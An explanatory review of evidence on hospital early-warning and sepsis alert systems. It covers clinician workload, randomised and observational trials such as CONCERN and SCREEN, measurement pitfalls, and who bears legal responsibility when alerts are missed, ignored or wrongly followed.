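Clinicians in general practice often say that decision support lengthens their consultations, but timed studies mostly don't confirm it. Fletcher and colleagues reviewed 95 articles on electronic tools, including many risk calculators and rule-based prompts. Of these, 72 reported perceived effects on consultation time. Clinicians thought the tool made consultations longer in 36 of the 72 articles and shorter in six. Researchers measured time objectively in 26 articles, including some of those 72. Three of the 26 suggested an increase, four a decrease and nine no effect, while the rest were unclear.

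The extra work that clinicians reported may still have been real. Fletcher and colleagues note that many tools were hardly used, which would limit their effect on consultation length. Averages can also hide differences between doctors. In one British study, 13 GPs (38%) felt that a diagnostic tool slowed them down. Their consultations took 15.5 minutes with the tool and 13.5 without it, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the GPs, there was no significant difference.

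Perceived workload may matter more for burnout than the hours spent on alerts. Fletcher and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Gregory and colleagues of US primary-care clinicians who received alerts in an EHR inbox. Clinicians who felt they had too little time to manage their alerts scored higher on two of three dimensions of burnout, but the hours clinicians spent on alerts did not predict burnout.

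The study used hours reported by the clinicians rather than audit logs. People are poor at remembering how long they spend on scattered small tasks, and these errors would make a real link harder to detect. The link with perceived workload could also run the other way, since an exhausted doctor may find the same inbox more oppressive. The study strongly supports asking staff how manageable their alerts feel, but it does little to justify ignoring the hours.

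Xia, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover*, analysed the audit logs of 432 ward nurses at a St. Louis hospital in 2022. Unexpectedly, nurses who interacted more with alerts were less likely to leave. After adjustment, nurses at the 75th percentile of alert activity had about half the odds of leaving of those at the 25th.

Alerts accounted for only 0.16% of the nurses' EHR actions, or about three actions per shift. The difference between those percentiles was roughly four actions, too few to be a likely reason for anyone to stay in a job. Nurses who answer alerts may instead have more time, more support or a stronger commitment to the hospital. Still, the finding suggests that a hospital shouldn't treat a high number of answered alerts as a sign of overloaded nurses.

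### Alerts among everything else

Staff already spend much of their day at a screen. The nurses in St. Louis used the EHR for a median of 260 minutes per shift, about a third of their time, and switched between charts 61 times. The emergency physicians in Henreid and colleagues' study spent almost 30 minutes at the computer for every scheduled hour of work, including time after the shift. Both studies appeared in 2026 but used older data, so they can't show whether newer AI documentation tools have reduced this time.

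Secure messages also take up part of clinicians' day. In *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians*, 3,239 hospital clinicians had a median of 16 messages a day. The number varied widely, with no messages on a third of days and more than 60 on about a quarter.

The largest count of hospital pages comes from Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*. Between January 2018 and June 2021, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center sent 1,519,445 pages about patients in 111,346 hospital stays outside intensive care, a median of nine pages per stay. The total excludes pages the researchers couldn't match to a stay. Most of the excluded pages seemed to be about matters such as scheduling and beds.

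The average stay had 13.65 pages over 5.6 days, or about 2.4 pages per patient per day, so 35 patients would generate about 85 pages a day. Kaiser's model produces one new alert a day for the same number of patients. A hospital with both rates would therefore have about one deterioration alert for every 85 pages. The pages go to many people, so this ratio doesn't show how many any one doctor or nurse receives. But it suggests that deterioration alerts add little to the volume of messages, and that the main problem may be noticing them among the rest.

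Outside hospital, messages keep arriving even when patients don't visit. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* compared physicians who cut their visits with those who didn't. A year later, visits among those who cut back had fallen by 33% relative to the other group, but their EHR time had fallen by only 21%.

Inbox work has also been growing. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* reports that cancer specialists' inbox time rose from 47 to 59 minutes a week. AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery* describes a US analysis in which patients wrote an average of 2.5 messages each in 2025, up from about one in 2020. Risk alerts sent to the same inbox add to this growing workload.

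### What economic models leave out

An economic study can understate the cost of an alert by counting the price of the software but not the work it creates. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) modelled the use of VitalCare, a Korean system that predicts death in intensive care within six hours. Some of the paper's authors work for the system's developer, AITRICS, which also supplied the estimated price of about $890 per monitored admission, although the academic researchers controlled the analysis.

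In the model, each quality-adjusted life year (equivalent to a year in full health) costs about $6,200, well below the Korean threshold of about $29,600. Lee and colleagues assumed that staff reassess the patient after a false alarm, but they assigned no cost to the reassessment or any tests that follow. They acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated the cost where false alarms create a lot of work.

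By the study's own figures, the system would remain cost-effective up to a price of about $4,840 per admission, which leaves a margin of roughly $3,950. If each false alarm cost $25 in staff time and tests, it would take about 158 false alarms per admission to use up that margin, so the omitted false-alarm work alone is unlikely to overturn the result.

The model's weaker assumption is that a correct alert lowers the patient's risk of death by 15%, a figure based on studies of intensive care specialists and remote intensive care monitoring. The model therefore includes the benefit of more specialist attention but not the cost of the extra staff time. If the true reduction were 5%, the system would still meet the threshold, but the margin would shrink to roughly $725, enough to cover 29 false alarms at $25 each. A patient who set off four false alarms a day would reach 29 in just over a week.

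### Can AI reduce the total workload?

Software can save time when it does a task that clinicians would otherwise do themselves. In the Mayo Clinic asthma trial, clinicians estimated that reviewing a child's chart took 3.5 minutes with the AI report and 11.3 minutes without it. These estimates come from a survey that 28 of the 42 clinicians completed, but Seol and colleagues did not time the reviews. Fletcher and colleagues cite firmer evidence for a heart-risk calculator, which cut the time to calculate a patient's risk and choose a treatment from 5 minutes 8 seconds to 1 minute 31 seconds.

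The saving from replacing manual early warning scores on a ward is likely to be much smaller. Nurses still have to count breaths and measure blood pressure, because the AI model needs those readings too. The software saves only the time spent adding up the score, and an EHR can do that for NEWS without machine learning. If a nurse has five patients, scores each of them three times in a shift and takes 20 seconds per score, she saves five minutes, compared with the 21 minutes that alerts take in the worked example.

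A hospital could save more staff time by replacing a less accurate alert with a better one. In the Yale comparison, eCART at a threshold of 94 would have flagged about four fewer new patients per campus per day than NEWS at 5. If each false alarm takes 24 minutes of staff time, as in the example, that would save each campus about an hour and a half a day. The hospital would have to switch off the NEWS alert to get this saving, because keeping both would leave staff with two sets of false alarms.

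Arvelo and colleagues conclude that a model that uses the pages staff already send can improve early warning "without increasing workload". Staff would not have to record anything new, but someone would have to check the patients the model flagged. When the researchers combined the pages with the Epic Deterioration Index to predict deterioration within 12 hours, only 10% of positive predictions were correct. They did not measure how long the checks would take.

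## Do patients do better when staff are alerted earlier?

Early alerts probably save some lives, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest. Two randomised trials, each covering about 60,000 hospital stays, reported lower mortality with alerts. Two much smaller trials found that alerts did not speed up treatment. Most of the other evidence comes from non-randomised studies, which tend to make alerts look more effective than they are.

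### CONCERN: turning nurses' worry into a score

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. The patient may look paler, or his blood pressure may take longer to recover after a nurse turns him in bed. An uneasy nurse might check him more often than the rules require, wake him at 3 am to take his blood pressure, or give him more of his as-needed medicines. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, calls such actions "informal ways that people show concern".

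CONCERN estimates a patient's risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as how often and at what hour they record measurements. Most other models rely on the measurements themselves. Colleagues rarely view the comments nurses write beside their readings, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. A nurse's worry can therefore be in the record for hours before a doctor hears of it.

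In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States either to show the CONCERN score or to continue as usual. On the units with CONCERN, the patient list showed nurses and prescribers a green, yellow or red icon that the software updated every hour. The icon was passive, and the hospitals did not change their rules on when to call for help.

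The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays in total. Rossetti and colleagues counted 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with CONCERN and 265 in 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for death was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), so a patient's risk of dying at any given moment was about 36% lower with CONCERN. Stays averaged 6.6 days with CONCERN and 7.2 without it, a reduction of 8.6%, although the paper gives 11.2%. Patients with CONCERN were slightly less likely to develop sepsis, and 25% more likely to be transferred unexpectedly to intensive care.

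These results are striking because nobody was required to respond to the icon, but they call for some caution because of how the researchers counted deaths. In the main analysis, they stopped following a patient at the first serious event. If a patient went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later, they counted a transfer but not a death. CONCERN increased transfers, so it could have lowered the count of deaths even if some of the transferred patients later died.

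This can't explain the whole result. Unexpected transfers were 0.18 percentage points more common with CONCERN, while counted deaths were 0.40 points less common. Even if every additional transferred patient had later died, that would account for less than half of the difference in deaths. But sepsis and cardiac arrest also ended follow-up, so a count of all deaths before discharge would be more convincing.

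In a follow-up analysis of 1,013 hospital stays with an unexpected transfer, listed in Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, patients from CONCERN wards were less likely to die than those from other wards. That is reassuring, but we would also see this result if the icon led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill. Gleason raises the same doubt about early rescues in general, asking, "was that rescue ever going to be needed?"

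NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. These raw percentages probably overstate the benefit, because intensive care units made up 12 of the 37 comparison units but only 9 of the 37 units with CONCERN. The hazard ratio is the better figure because it accounts for time in intensive care.

In a commentary on the trial for clinicians, Liu advises hospitals to add intensive care capacity before introducing such a system. The hazard ratio for transfers implies about 100 extra transfers over the trial, or roughly one a week in each health system. That seems manageable unless the intensive care unit is already full.

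CONCERN's dependence on nurses' habits may also limit where it works. Gleason notes that charting differs between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit, and that a busy nurse may take a patient's vital signs but enter them much later. Columbia DBMI lists a test of the same modelling approach on records from 208 US hospitals. The test is evidence that the approach can predict deterioration elsewhere, but it doesn't show that patients there would live longer.

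### SCREEN: a benefit that appears only after adjustment

The SCREEN trial tested a rule-based sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Under the plan in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, a patient gets one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness, and two points within 12 hours trigger the alert. The nurse then has to notify a doctor, who records whether the patient seems to have sepsis.

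SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards start getting the alert at different times, in random order. The software first ran silently on all the wards. The researchers then switched on the visible alert for five wards at a time until every ward had it.

According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of the 29,442 patients on wards with the alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the 30,613 on wards without it. After the planned adjustment for time period and ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

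The adjustment makes such a difference because most patients without the alert came early in the trial and most patients with it came later, during the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of patients with the alert had a COVID-19 diagnosis, compared with 5.2% of those without it. A fair comparison has to adjust for such differences, but the estimated benefit then depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alert from everything else that changed over those 22 months.

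The table converts the adjusted results into approximate changes for every 1,000 patients admitted.

| Outcome | Rate without the alert | Change per 1,000 patients with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 5 fewer |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.8% | 4 fewer |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 2.0% | 2 fewer |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 3.6% | 7 more |
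| Emergency call for a cardiac arrest or collapse | 0.6% | 1 or 2 more |
| *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics | 0.5% | 1 or 2 more |

Some patients may have needed dialysis only because the alert kept them alive, but five extra survivors cannot account for all seven extra patients on dialysis. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* notes that the rise in emergency calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests. Hospital stays were slightly shorter with the alert.

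It is unclear how the alert would have prevented so many deaths. The adjusted result implies about 140 fewer deaths among the patients with the alert. Staff ordered intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert for 14.4% of patients if the alert was visible and 6.8% if it was silent, a difference of about 330 patients. If early fluids alone explained the result, they would have saved more than four in ten of those 330 patients, which isn't credible.

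Antibiotic orders did not rise significantly in those 12 hours, and mortality fell even among patients with no documented infection. The conversation between nurse and doctor may therefore have mattered more than the treatment for sepsis. The adjustment may also have exaggerated the benefit.

### Two trials without an improvement

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial of machine-learning alerts in four children's emergency departments. Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. The models ran when a child arrived and again two hours later, to identify children who were at high risk of septic shock but not yet in it.

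Of more than 200,000 visits, 1,331 involved a child with suspected sepsis who met the trial's criteria. Within an hour of suspecting sepsis, staff gave antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid to 39.0% of the children treated with the alert in use and 38.9% of those treated without it. The alert did not measurably reduce the number of children who went into shock. However, the odds ratio of 1.12 had a confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.46, so the trial could have missed a large benefit or a large harm.

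The main outcome may also have missed some of the alert's effect. If the alert makes a doctor suspect sepsis half an hour sooner, the one-hour clock also starts half an hour sooner, so the child gets treatment earlier but the percentage treated "within an hour" stays the same. Staff said they found the alert valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months later. Clinicians can therefore like an alert, and a hospital can keep it, without evidence that it helps patients.

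A trial at Stanford tested a rule-based alert for severe sepsis on medical and surgical wards. The software randomly assigned 1,123 patients who met its criteria to an active or a silent alert. The active alert paged a nurse trained in intensive care and, for medical patients, the treating doctor. Of the patients with an active alert, 35% had new antibiotic orders within three hours, compared with 37% of those with a silent one (p = 0.53).

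This alert often came too late to change anything, because two-thirds of the patients were already on antibiotics when it fired. It did have many of the features usually recommended for alerts. It was correct about 61% of the time, it reached a nurse whose job was to help with deteriorating patients, and the hospital had trained staff in what to do next.

The Stanford result is fairly strong evidence about antibiotics, since the figures rule out an increase of more than about four percentage points, but it provides little evidence about survival. In-hospital mortality at 30 days was 6.2% with the active alert and 6.8% with the silent one, and with so few patients, the true effect could range from about 40% fewer deaths to 40% more. The researchers had planned to include 3,000 patients, but the hospital's quality committee stopped the randomisation early so that every eligible patient could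 have the alert.

Other randomised evidence is just as mixed. The SCREEN plan cites two trials, of 442 and 417 patients, in which sepsis alerts in intensive care showed no benefit. In another trial it cites, adding machine learning to an existing alert shortened hospital stays from 13.0 to 10.3 days and lowered mortality.

### Why studies without randomisation look better

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 that reported deaths, the risk of dying was 19% lower with an alert (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Only one of the 22 studies was randomised, the trial of Epic's sepsis model with 598 patients. In ten, staff gave the alert without software, for example by an announcement in the department, so the result isn't specific to software, let alone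 AI.

Electronic alerts had a clearer link with lower mortality than manual ones, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that electronic alerts work better. Kim and colleagues also found signs that researchers had published favourable results on time to antibiotics more readily than unfavourable ones. Of two other reviews they cite, one of 36 studies found a 29% reduction in mortality and one of 16 studies found no significant change. Combining more studies can't resolve this difference if most of them share the same biases.

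**Deaths may already have been falling before hospitals introduced alerts.** Hospitals tend to improve other parts of care at the same time. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients at four English NHS trusts between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the trusts introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was statistically significant at only two of the three trusts that had introduced a screening tool.

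*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint on Epic's sepsis model, tries to deal with this problem the way Boussina and colleagues did with COMPOSER, by using data from earlier patients to predict what would have happened without the alert. Clinicians at one health system first saw the Epic alerts in August 2024. Between late August and late December that year, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with a predicted 1.82%.

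That is a third fewer deaths from all causes, which is hard to believe because a sepsis alert would have had to prevent many deaths from other conditions, such as strokes and cancer. The number of hospital stays in the data also fell from about 195 a day before the launch to 111 a day after it, so the two groups may not be comparable. For example, if the later data left out patients who were still in hospital when collection ended, the study would have missed many of the longest stays and some deaths. The earlier period also included a whole winter, while the later one ended on 26 December.

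**Patients whose alerts get a quick response differ from other patients.** The main study of deaths under TREWS (Adams et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (about 19% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

All the patients in the comparison had an alert, and nobody randomised which alerts clinicians would confirm, although Scientific American called this research a trial whose results suggest that TREWS reduced mortality. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but those whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly may still have differed from the rest in ways the record doesn't capture, as with the TREWS figures on time to antibiotics. The result is better evidence for evaluating alerts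 promptly than for what would happen if a hospital switched them off.

**An alert can change who counts as having sepsis.** Suppose a hospital identifies 100 patients with sepsis in a year, and 15 of them die. The next year it introduces an alert, which leads staff to diagnose 25 milder cases they would previously have recorded as something else. If one of those 25 patients dies and deaths among the other 100 stay at 15, sepsis mortality falls from 15% to 12.8% (16 of 125). That is a relative drop of about 15%, even though the alert has not saved anyone.

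Researchers can't always avoid this problem by searching the records for signs of infection instead of relying on the diagnosis. Many count orders for blood cultures and antibiotics as signs of a suspected infection, and an alert can increase those orders. In SCREEN, patients who triggered an alert had blood cultures during 60% of ward stays when the alert was visible and 50% when it was silent. SCREEN avoided the problem in its main result by comparing deaths among all eligible patients on the wards, whether or not they had sepsis. CONCERN also included patients without sepsis, but its death count excluded patients who died after developing sepsis.

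### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

If staff respond to an alert and the patient stays well, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. A hospital that judges its alerts by how many flagged patients deteriorate can therefore conclude that a useful alert is getting worse.

Of 1,000 hypothetical ward patients, 40 will deteriorate without extra treatment. The system flags 100 patients, including 20 of those 40. In the second column, staff treat all 20 early and prevent half of the deteriorations.

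| | Nobody responds to the alerts | Staff respond and prevent 10 deteriorations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 40 | 30 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Apparent PPV | 20% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 50% | 33% |

The patients have done better, but both measures of accuracy have fallen. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will rate patients like the ten who were rescued as low-risk and may stop flagging them.

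The opposite error is also possible, because many models count a transfer to intensive care as deterioration. If an alert makes a doctor nervous enough to transfer a patient who would have recovered on the ward, the alert is counted as correct. PPV could therefore rise while staff treat more patients unnecessarily.

Running the alert silently for some patients solves both problems, because it shows what happens to flagged patients when staff don't know about the flag. SCREEN and the Stanford trial both did this. Some clinicians will be uneasy about withholding a warning, but before a trial nobody knows whether the warning helps.

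### Better compliance, and more treatment

Because deaths are rare, hospitals often judge sepsis programmes by whether staff follow treatment guidelines. A San Diego trial shows why this can mislead, although it did not test an early warning alert. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) tested AI feedback to emergency physicians about patients they had already treated.

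In the trial, a large language model checked each patient's record at discharge for compliance with SEP-1, the US government's measure of sepsis care. Emergency department leaders reviewed the result before it went to the treating team. Checking a chart by hand takes 63 steps, according to UC San Diego Health (2026), so hospitals usually review only a few cases, months later.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 physicians to receive this feedback or not. Care met the standard for 82.9% of patients whose physicians received feedback and 70.1% of the others. Neither 30-day mortality nor admissions to intensive care differed significantly between the groups.

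The trial had only 301 patients, too few to detect a realistic change in mortality. If about 10% of patients would normally die, as in San Diego's earlier sepsis study, cutting deaths by a fifth would mean three or four fewer deaths in the feedback group. The improvement in SEP-1 compliance may also partly reflect better documentation rather than better care. The largest difference was in the requirement for a large volume of intravenous fluid, which 13.2% of the comparison group failed, compared with 1.7% of the feedback group. Whether a patient meets that requirement depends heavily on how doctors document their decisions. About 16% of each group failed SEP-1 only for other reasons.

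The physicians also knew whether they were receiving feedback, and this could have affected which patients entered the analysis. The feedback group had 180 patients and the comparison group had 121. Three of the researchers, including Aaron Boussina, co-founded and hold equity in Clairyon, a digital health company that helped fund the study.

Even if compliance does mean more treatment, more treatment does not help every patient. The standard fluid dose is 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient. That can restore blood pressure in septic shock but may overload a weak heart. Stanford researchers surveyed the doctors of 26 patients who had confirmed severe sepsis and signs that called for the full dose. Only two of the doctors had given it, and the others' most common reason was fear of fluid overload. An alert that led more of them to give the full dose could have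 helped some of these patients and harmed others.

Unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects, drug resistance and bowel infections such as *C. difficile*. In SCREEN, 81% of patients with a visible alert started new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72% of those with a silent one, and *C. difficile* infections became more common. An earlier study cited in the SCREEN plan also found that antibiotic use and *C. difficile* infections increased after a hospital introduced a sepsis alert.

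Alerts do not necessarily increase antibiotic use, though. In the Epic preprint, 43.5% of patients received antibiotics once clinicians could see the alerts, compared with a predicted 47.0%, but this comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for deaths. A hospital should at least track antibiotic use in patients who turn out not to have an infection, because the drugs can harm these patients without helping them.

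### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Trial | Type of alert | Size | Main result, with and without the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Machine learning, passive icon | 60,893 stays | Lower mortality (adjusted hazard ratio 0.64) |
| SCREEN | Rule-based, needs an answer | 60,055 patients | Lower mortality after adjustment (relative risk 0.85) |
| Children's emergency departments | Machine learning, infrequent | 1,331 visits | Treated within an hour: 39.0% and 38.9% |
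| Stanford wards | Rule-based, page to a nurse and often a doctor | 1,123 patients | New antibiotics within three hours: 35% and 37% |

The type of technology doesn't explain why some alerts improved outcomes and others didn't, because both groups include a machine-learning alert and a rule-based one. A strict response procedure doesn't explain it either. Stanford saw no improvement despite having a dedicated nurse and a standard procedure, while CONCERN saw improvement with only an icon.

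The trials' results differ partly because of their size. The two that reported lower mortality were about 50 times as large as the other two, which were too small to detect a 15% reduction in deaths. The small trials therefore don't contradict the large ones on survival, but they do show that an alert can fail to speed up the treatment it is supposed to prompt.

Alerts probably also help more when they give staff new information. Many of the Stanford doctors said the alert did not reflect a real change in the patient's condition, and most of the patients were already on antibiotics. CONCERN, by contrast, gave doctors information they would not usually have seen. That may also be why, in another analysis listed by Columbia DBMI, CONCERN had a larger effect on mortality for patients whose first language was not English. These patients may find it harder to tell a doctor they feel worse, so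 they may benefit more when the doctor can see that a nurse is worried.

The successful alerts may also work by getting staff to reassess the patient, whatever the cause of the problem. CONCERN, the programmes at Kaiser Permanente and RWJBarnabas, and the Stanford huddle all cover deterioration in general. SCREEN's alert was for sepsis, but patients without a documented infection seemed to benefit as well. A doctor who reassesses a patient may find a bleed or a blood clot, and a study that measures only the time to antibiotics would not capture this. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these trials recorded in detail what staff did differently.

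*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* argues that such studies evaluate the model together with the way staff use it. A hospital that buys CONCERN or copies SCREEN's rules can't assume it will get the same result, particularly if its staff already recognise most deteriorating patients in time.

A large hospital can test whether earlier alerts help its patients at little extra cost. Large hospitals usually introduce an alert a few wards at a time, so they could choose the order at random, run the alert without showing it to staff on the wards still waiting, and count all deaths on every ward. They would also need to agree in advance not to do what Stanford did and switch the alert on everywhere before the trial ends.

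## Who is responsible when an alert is missed, ignored or wrongly followed?

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear enough fluid, so a large volume could have built up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

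The flag may have been right, since low blood pressure can be a sign of sepsis and Scientific American does not report whether the woman had it. The danger came from a protocol that called for fluids on the basis of the flag alone. A more accurate model would not have removed that danger, because patients on dialysis get sepsis too.

Four parties share responsibility for an alert, and they control different things. Clinicians decide what to do for each patient. The hospital sets the alert threshold, chooses who receives the alert, writes the protocol and decides how many staff are on duty to follow it. The developer builds the model and has to tell hospitals how accurate it is, and for which patients. The regulator decides how much evidence the developer needs before selling the model.

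Courts address only part of the question of responsibility. In the United States, an injured patient usually sues under state negligence law and has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby harmed them. The standard is what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done, and lawyers normally establish it through expert witnesses. Few published rulings deal with AI early warning alerts, so lawyers have to reason from general principles.

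| Failure | What the clinician could have done | What the hospital could have done | What the developer could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore a correct alert | Checked the patient | Passed the unanswered alert to someone else | Shown what had changed |
| Staff follow a wrong alert | Examined the patient before treating | Made the alert prompt an assessment, not a treatment | Warned about patients for whom the model is unreliable |
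| The software never flags the patient | Noticed the decline without a prompt | Tested the threshold and kept up routine checks | Found and disclosed the gap |

### A correct alert that nobody acts on

Suppose the response-team nurse had ignored the page about the woman recovering from bowel surgery, and the patient had collapsed at noon. A US court would ask whether a careful nurse would have gone to look, because ignoring an alert is not automatically negligent.

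In the US federal case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that skipping a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Courts rarely make this calculation in malpractice cases, but it helps show what staff can reasonably be expected to do about an imperfect alert.

If one flag in nine is correct, and prompt checks save one in every 50 correctly flagged patients, staff would have to check 450 flagged patients to save one life. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 75 hours, which few jurors would think too much. But 400 of those patients do not have sepsis, so the same calculation doesn't justify giving all 450 antibiotics and two litres of fluid. Staff can therefore have a duty to check a patient after an alert like this without having a duty to treat.

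The ten minutes a nurse spends answering an alert may matter far more than her wages for that time if another patient needs her. A nurse who left a page unanswered because she was resuscitating someone was probably not careless, but the hospital may have been if it knew that one nurse could not cover all the pages.

The patient's family would also have to prove causation, which is hard because the average benefit of early alerts is modest. Most US courts ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose that ignoring an alert raises a patient's risk of death from 10% to 12%. Of every 12 patients who die after an ignored alert, 10 would have died anyway, so the chance that the delay caused any one death is about 17%, and on those figures alone the family would lose. Massachusetts and some other states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, while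 English courts have refused it in medical cases. The woman with the leaking bowel would have a stronger claim than these averages suggest, because surgeons could testify about what an earlier operation would have changed for her.

A US hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the nurses it employs, and it can also be liable for its own failings. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital where a young man had lost his leg after doctors put it in a cast. The jury could reasonably have found that the nurses should have recognised the failing circulation, told the doctor, and gone to the hospital authorities if he did nothing. Under that reasoning, a hospital is in a weak position if it gives its nurses no one to call when a doctor ignores an alert.

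One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how documenting a decision to accept or reject an AI recommendation could affect liability. But the software usually logs a dismissed alert even if the clinician gives no reason. The dismissal is generally easier to defend if the clinician wrote a short reason at the time, such as "examined, pulse settled after pain relief".

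### A wrong alert that staff follow

If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, the protocol would not have fully protected him. A US court can treat a hospital protocol as evidence of proper care, but it would still ask whether a careful nurse who had seen the catheter would have given the fluids. The charge nurse, who repeated the instruction after hearing the objection, would face the same question. The hospital would have to explain why its protocol allowed fluids to start before anyone had assessed the patient's kidneys.

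English law reaches a similar result by a different test. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the decision, and *Bolitho* (1997) adds that the opinion must stand up to logic. A doctor who followed a wrong alert would need to show that responsible colleagues would have treated the patient the same way, not just that the software recommended it.

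Physicians nevertheless see their hospital's rules as protection. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), physicians wanted AI tools to display the hospital's guidelines beside each recommendation, and one said this "very much protects you from liability". Displaying the guidelines could help a doctor who is unsure what the hospital expects, but it could also make it harder for the doctor to reject an unsuitable treatment, because doing so would mean going against both the software and the guideline.

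A patient might also sue the developer. US state law allows claims over defective products and inadequate warnings, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The developer can also point to instructions that tell clinicians not to rely on the alert alone. The EU is making such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless.

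### A patient the software never flags

Every alert threshold leaves some patients unflagged. In the study behind the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 clearance of TREWS, 48 of 233 patients with sepsis had no flag within 24 hours of its onset (FDA, 2026).

Clinicians have the same duty to notice when a patient is getting worse as they had before the hospital bought the software. The lack of an alert is a poor defence if the signs were visible at the bedside. Relying too much on the software can make those signs harder to notice.

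A missed patient doesn't prove that the hospital chose its alert threshold carelessly, since a lower threshold would have produced more false alarms. The hospital could defend its choice by showing that it tested several thresholds on its own patients and recorded why it picked the one it did. Its defence would be much weaker if it had never run such a test, or had cut routine observations because the software was monitoring patients.

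The developer bears more responsibility if the model fails in a group it was supposed to cover. The clearance documents for TREWS list groups in which the developer has not validated it, including children, patients in labour and maternity units, and anyone who has had surgery in the past 90 minutes. A hospital that runs the software on its maternity ward therefore takes on a risk the developer has disclosed.

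Cases in which no alert fired are also the hardest to investigate, because they may leave nothing in the log, whereas an ignored alert is recorded with a time and a name. Unless the hospital keeps every risk estimate, including those below the alert threshold, nobody can tell later whether the model rated the patient as safe, lacked the data to estimate the risk, or had stopped running.

### How jurors judge clinicians who reject AI advice

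Experiments suggest that US jurors are often harder on doctors who reject AI advice than on those who follow it. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an early test with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each person read one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommended a standard or unusual drug dose, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the system recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not similarly protect physicians.

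Radiology experiments have tested a situation closer to a missed alert. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarise work by Bernstein and colleagues in which a radiologist overlooks an abnormality. Mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed it than if the AI had found it. Their judgments also changed when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

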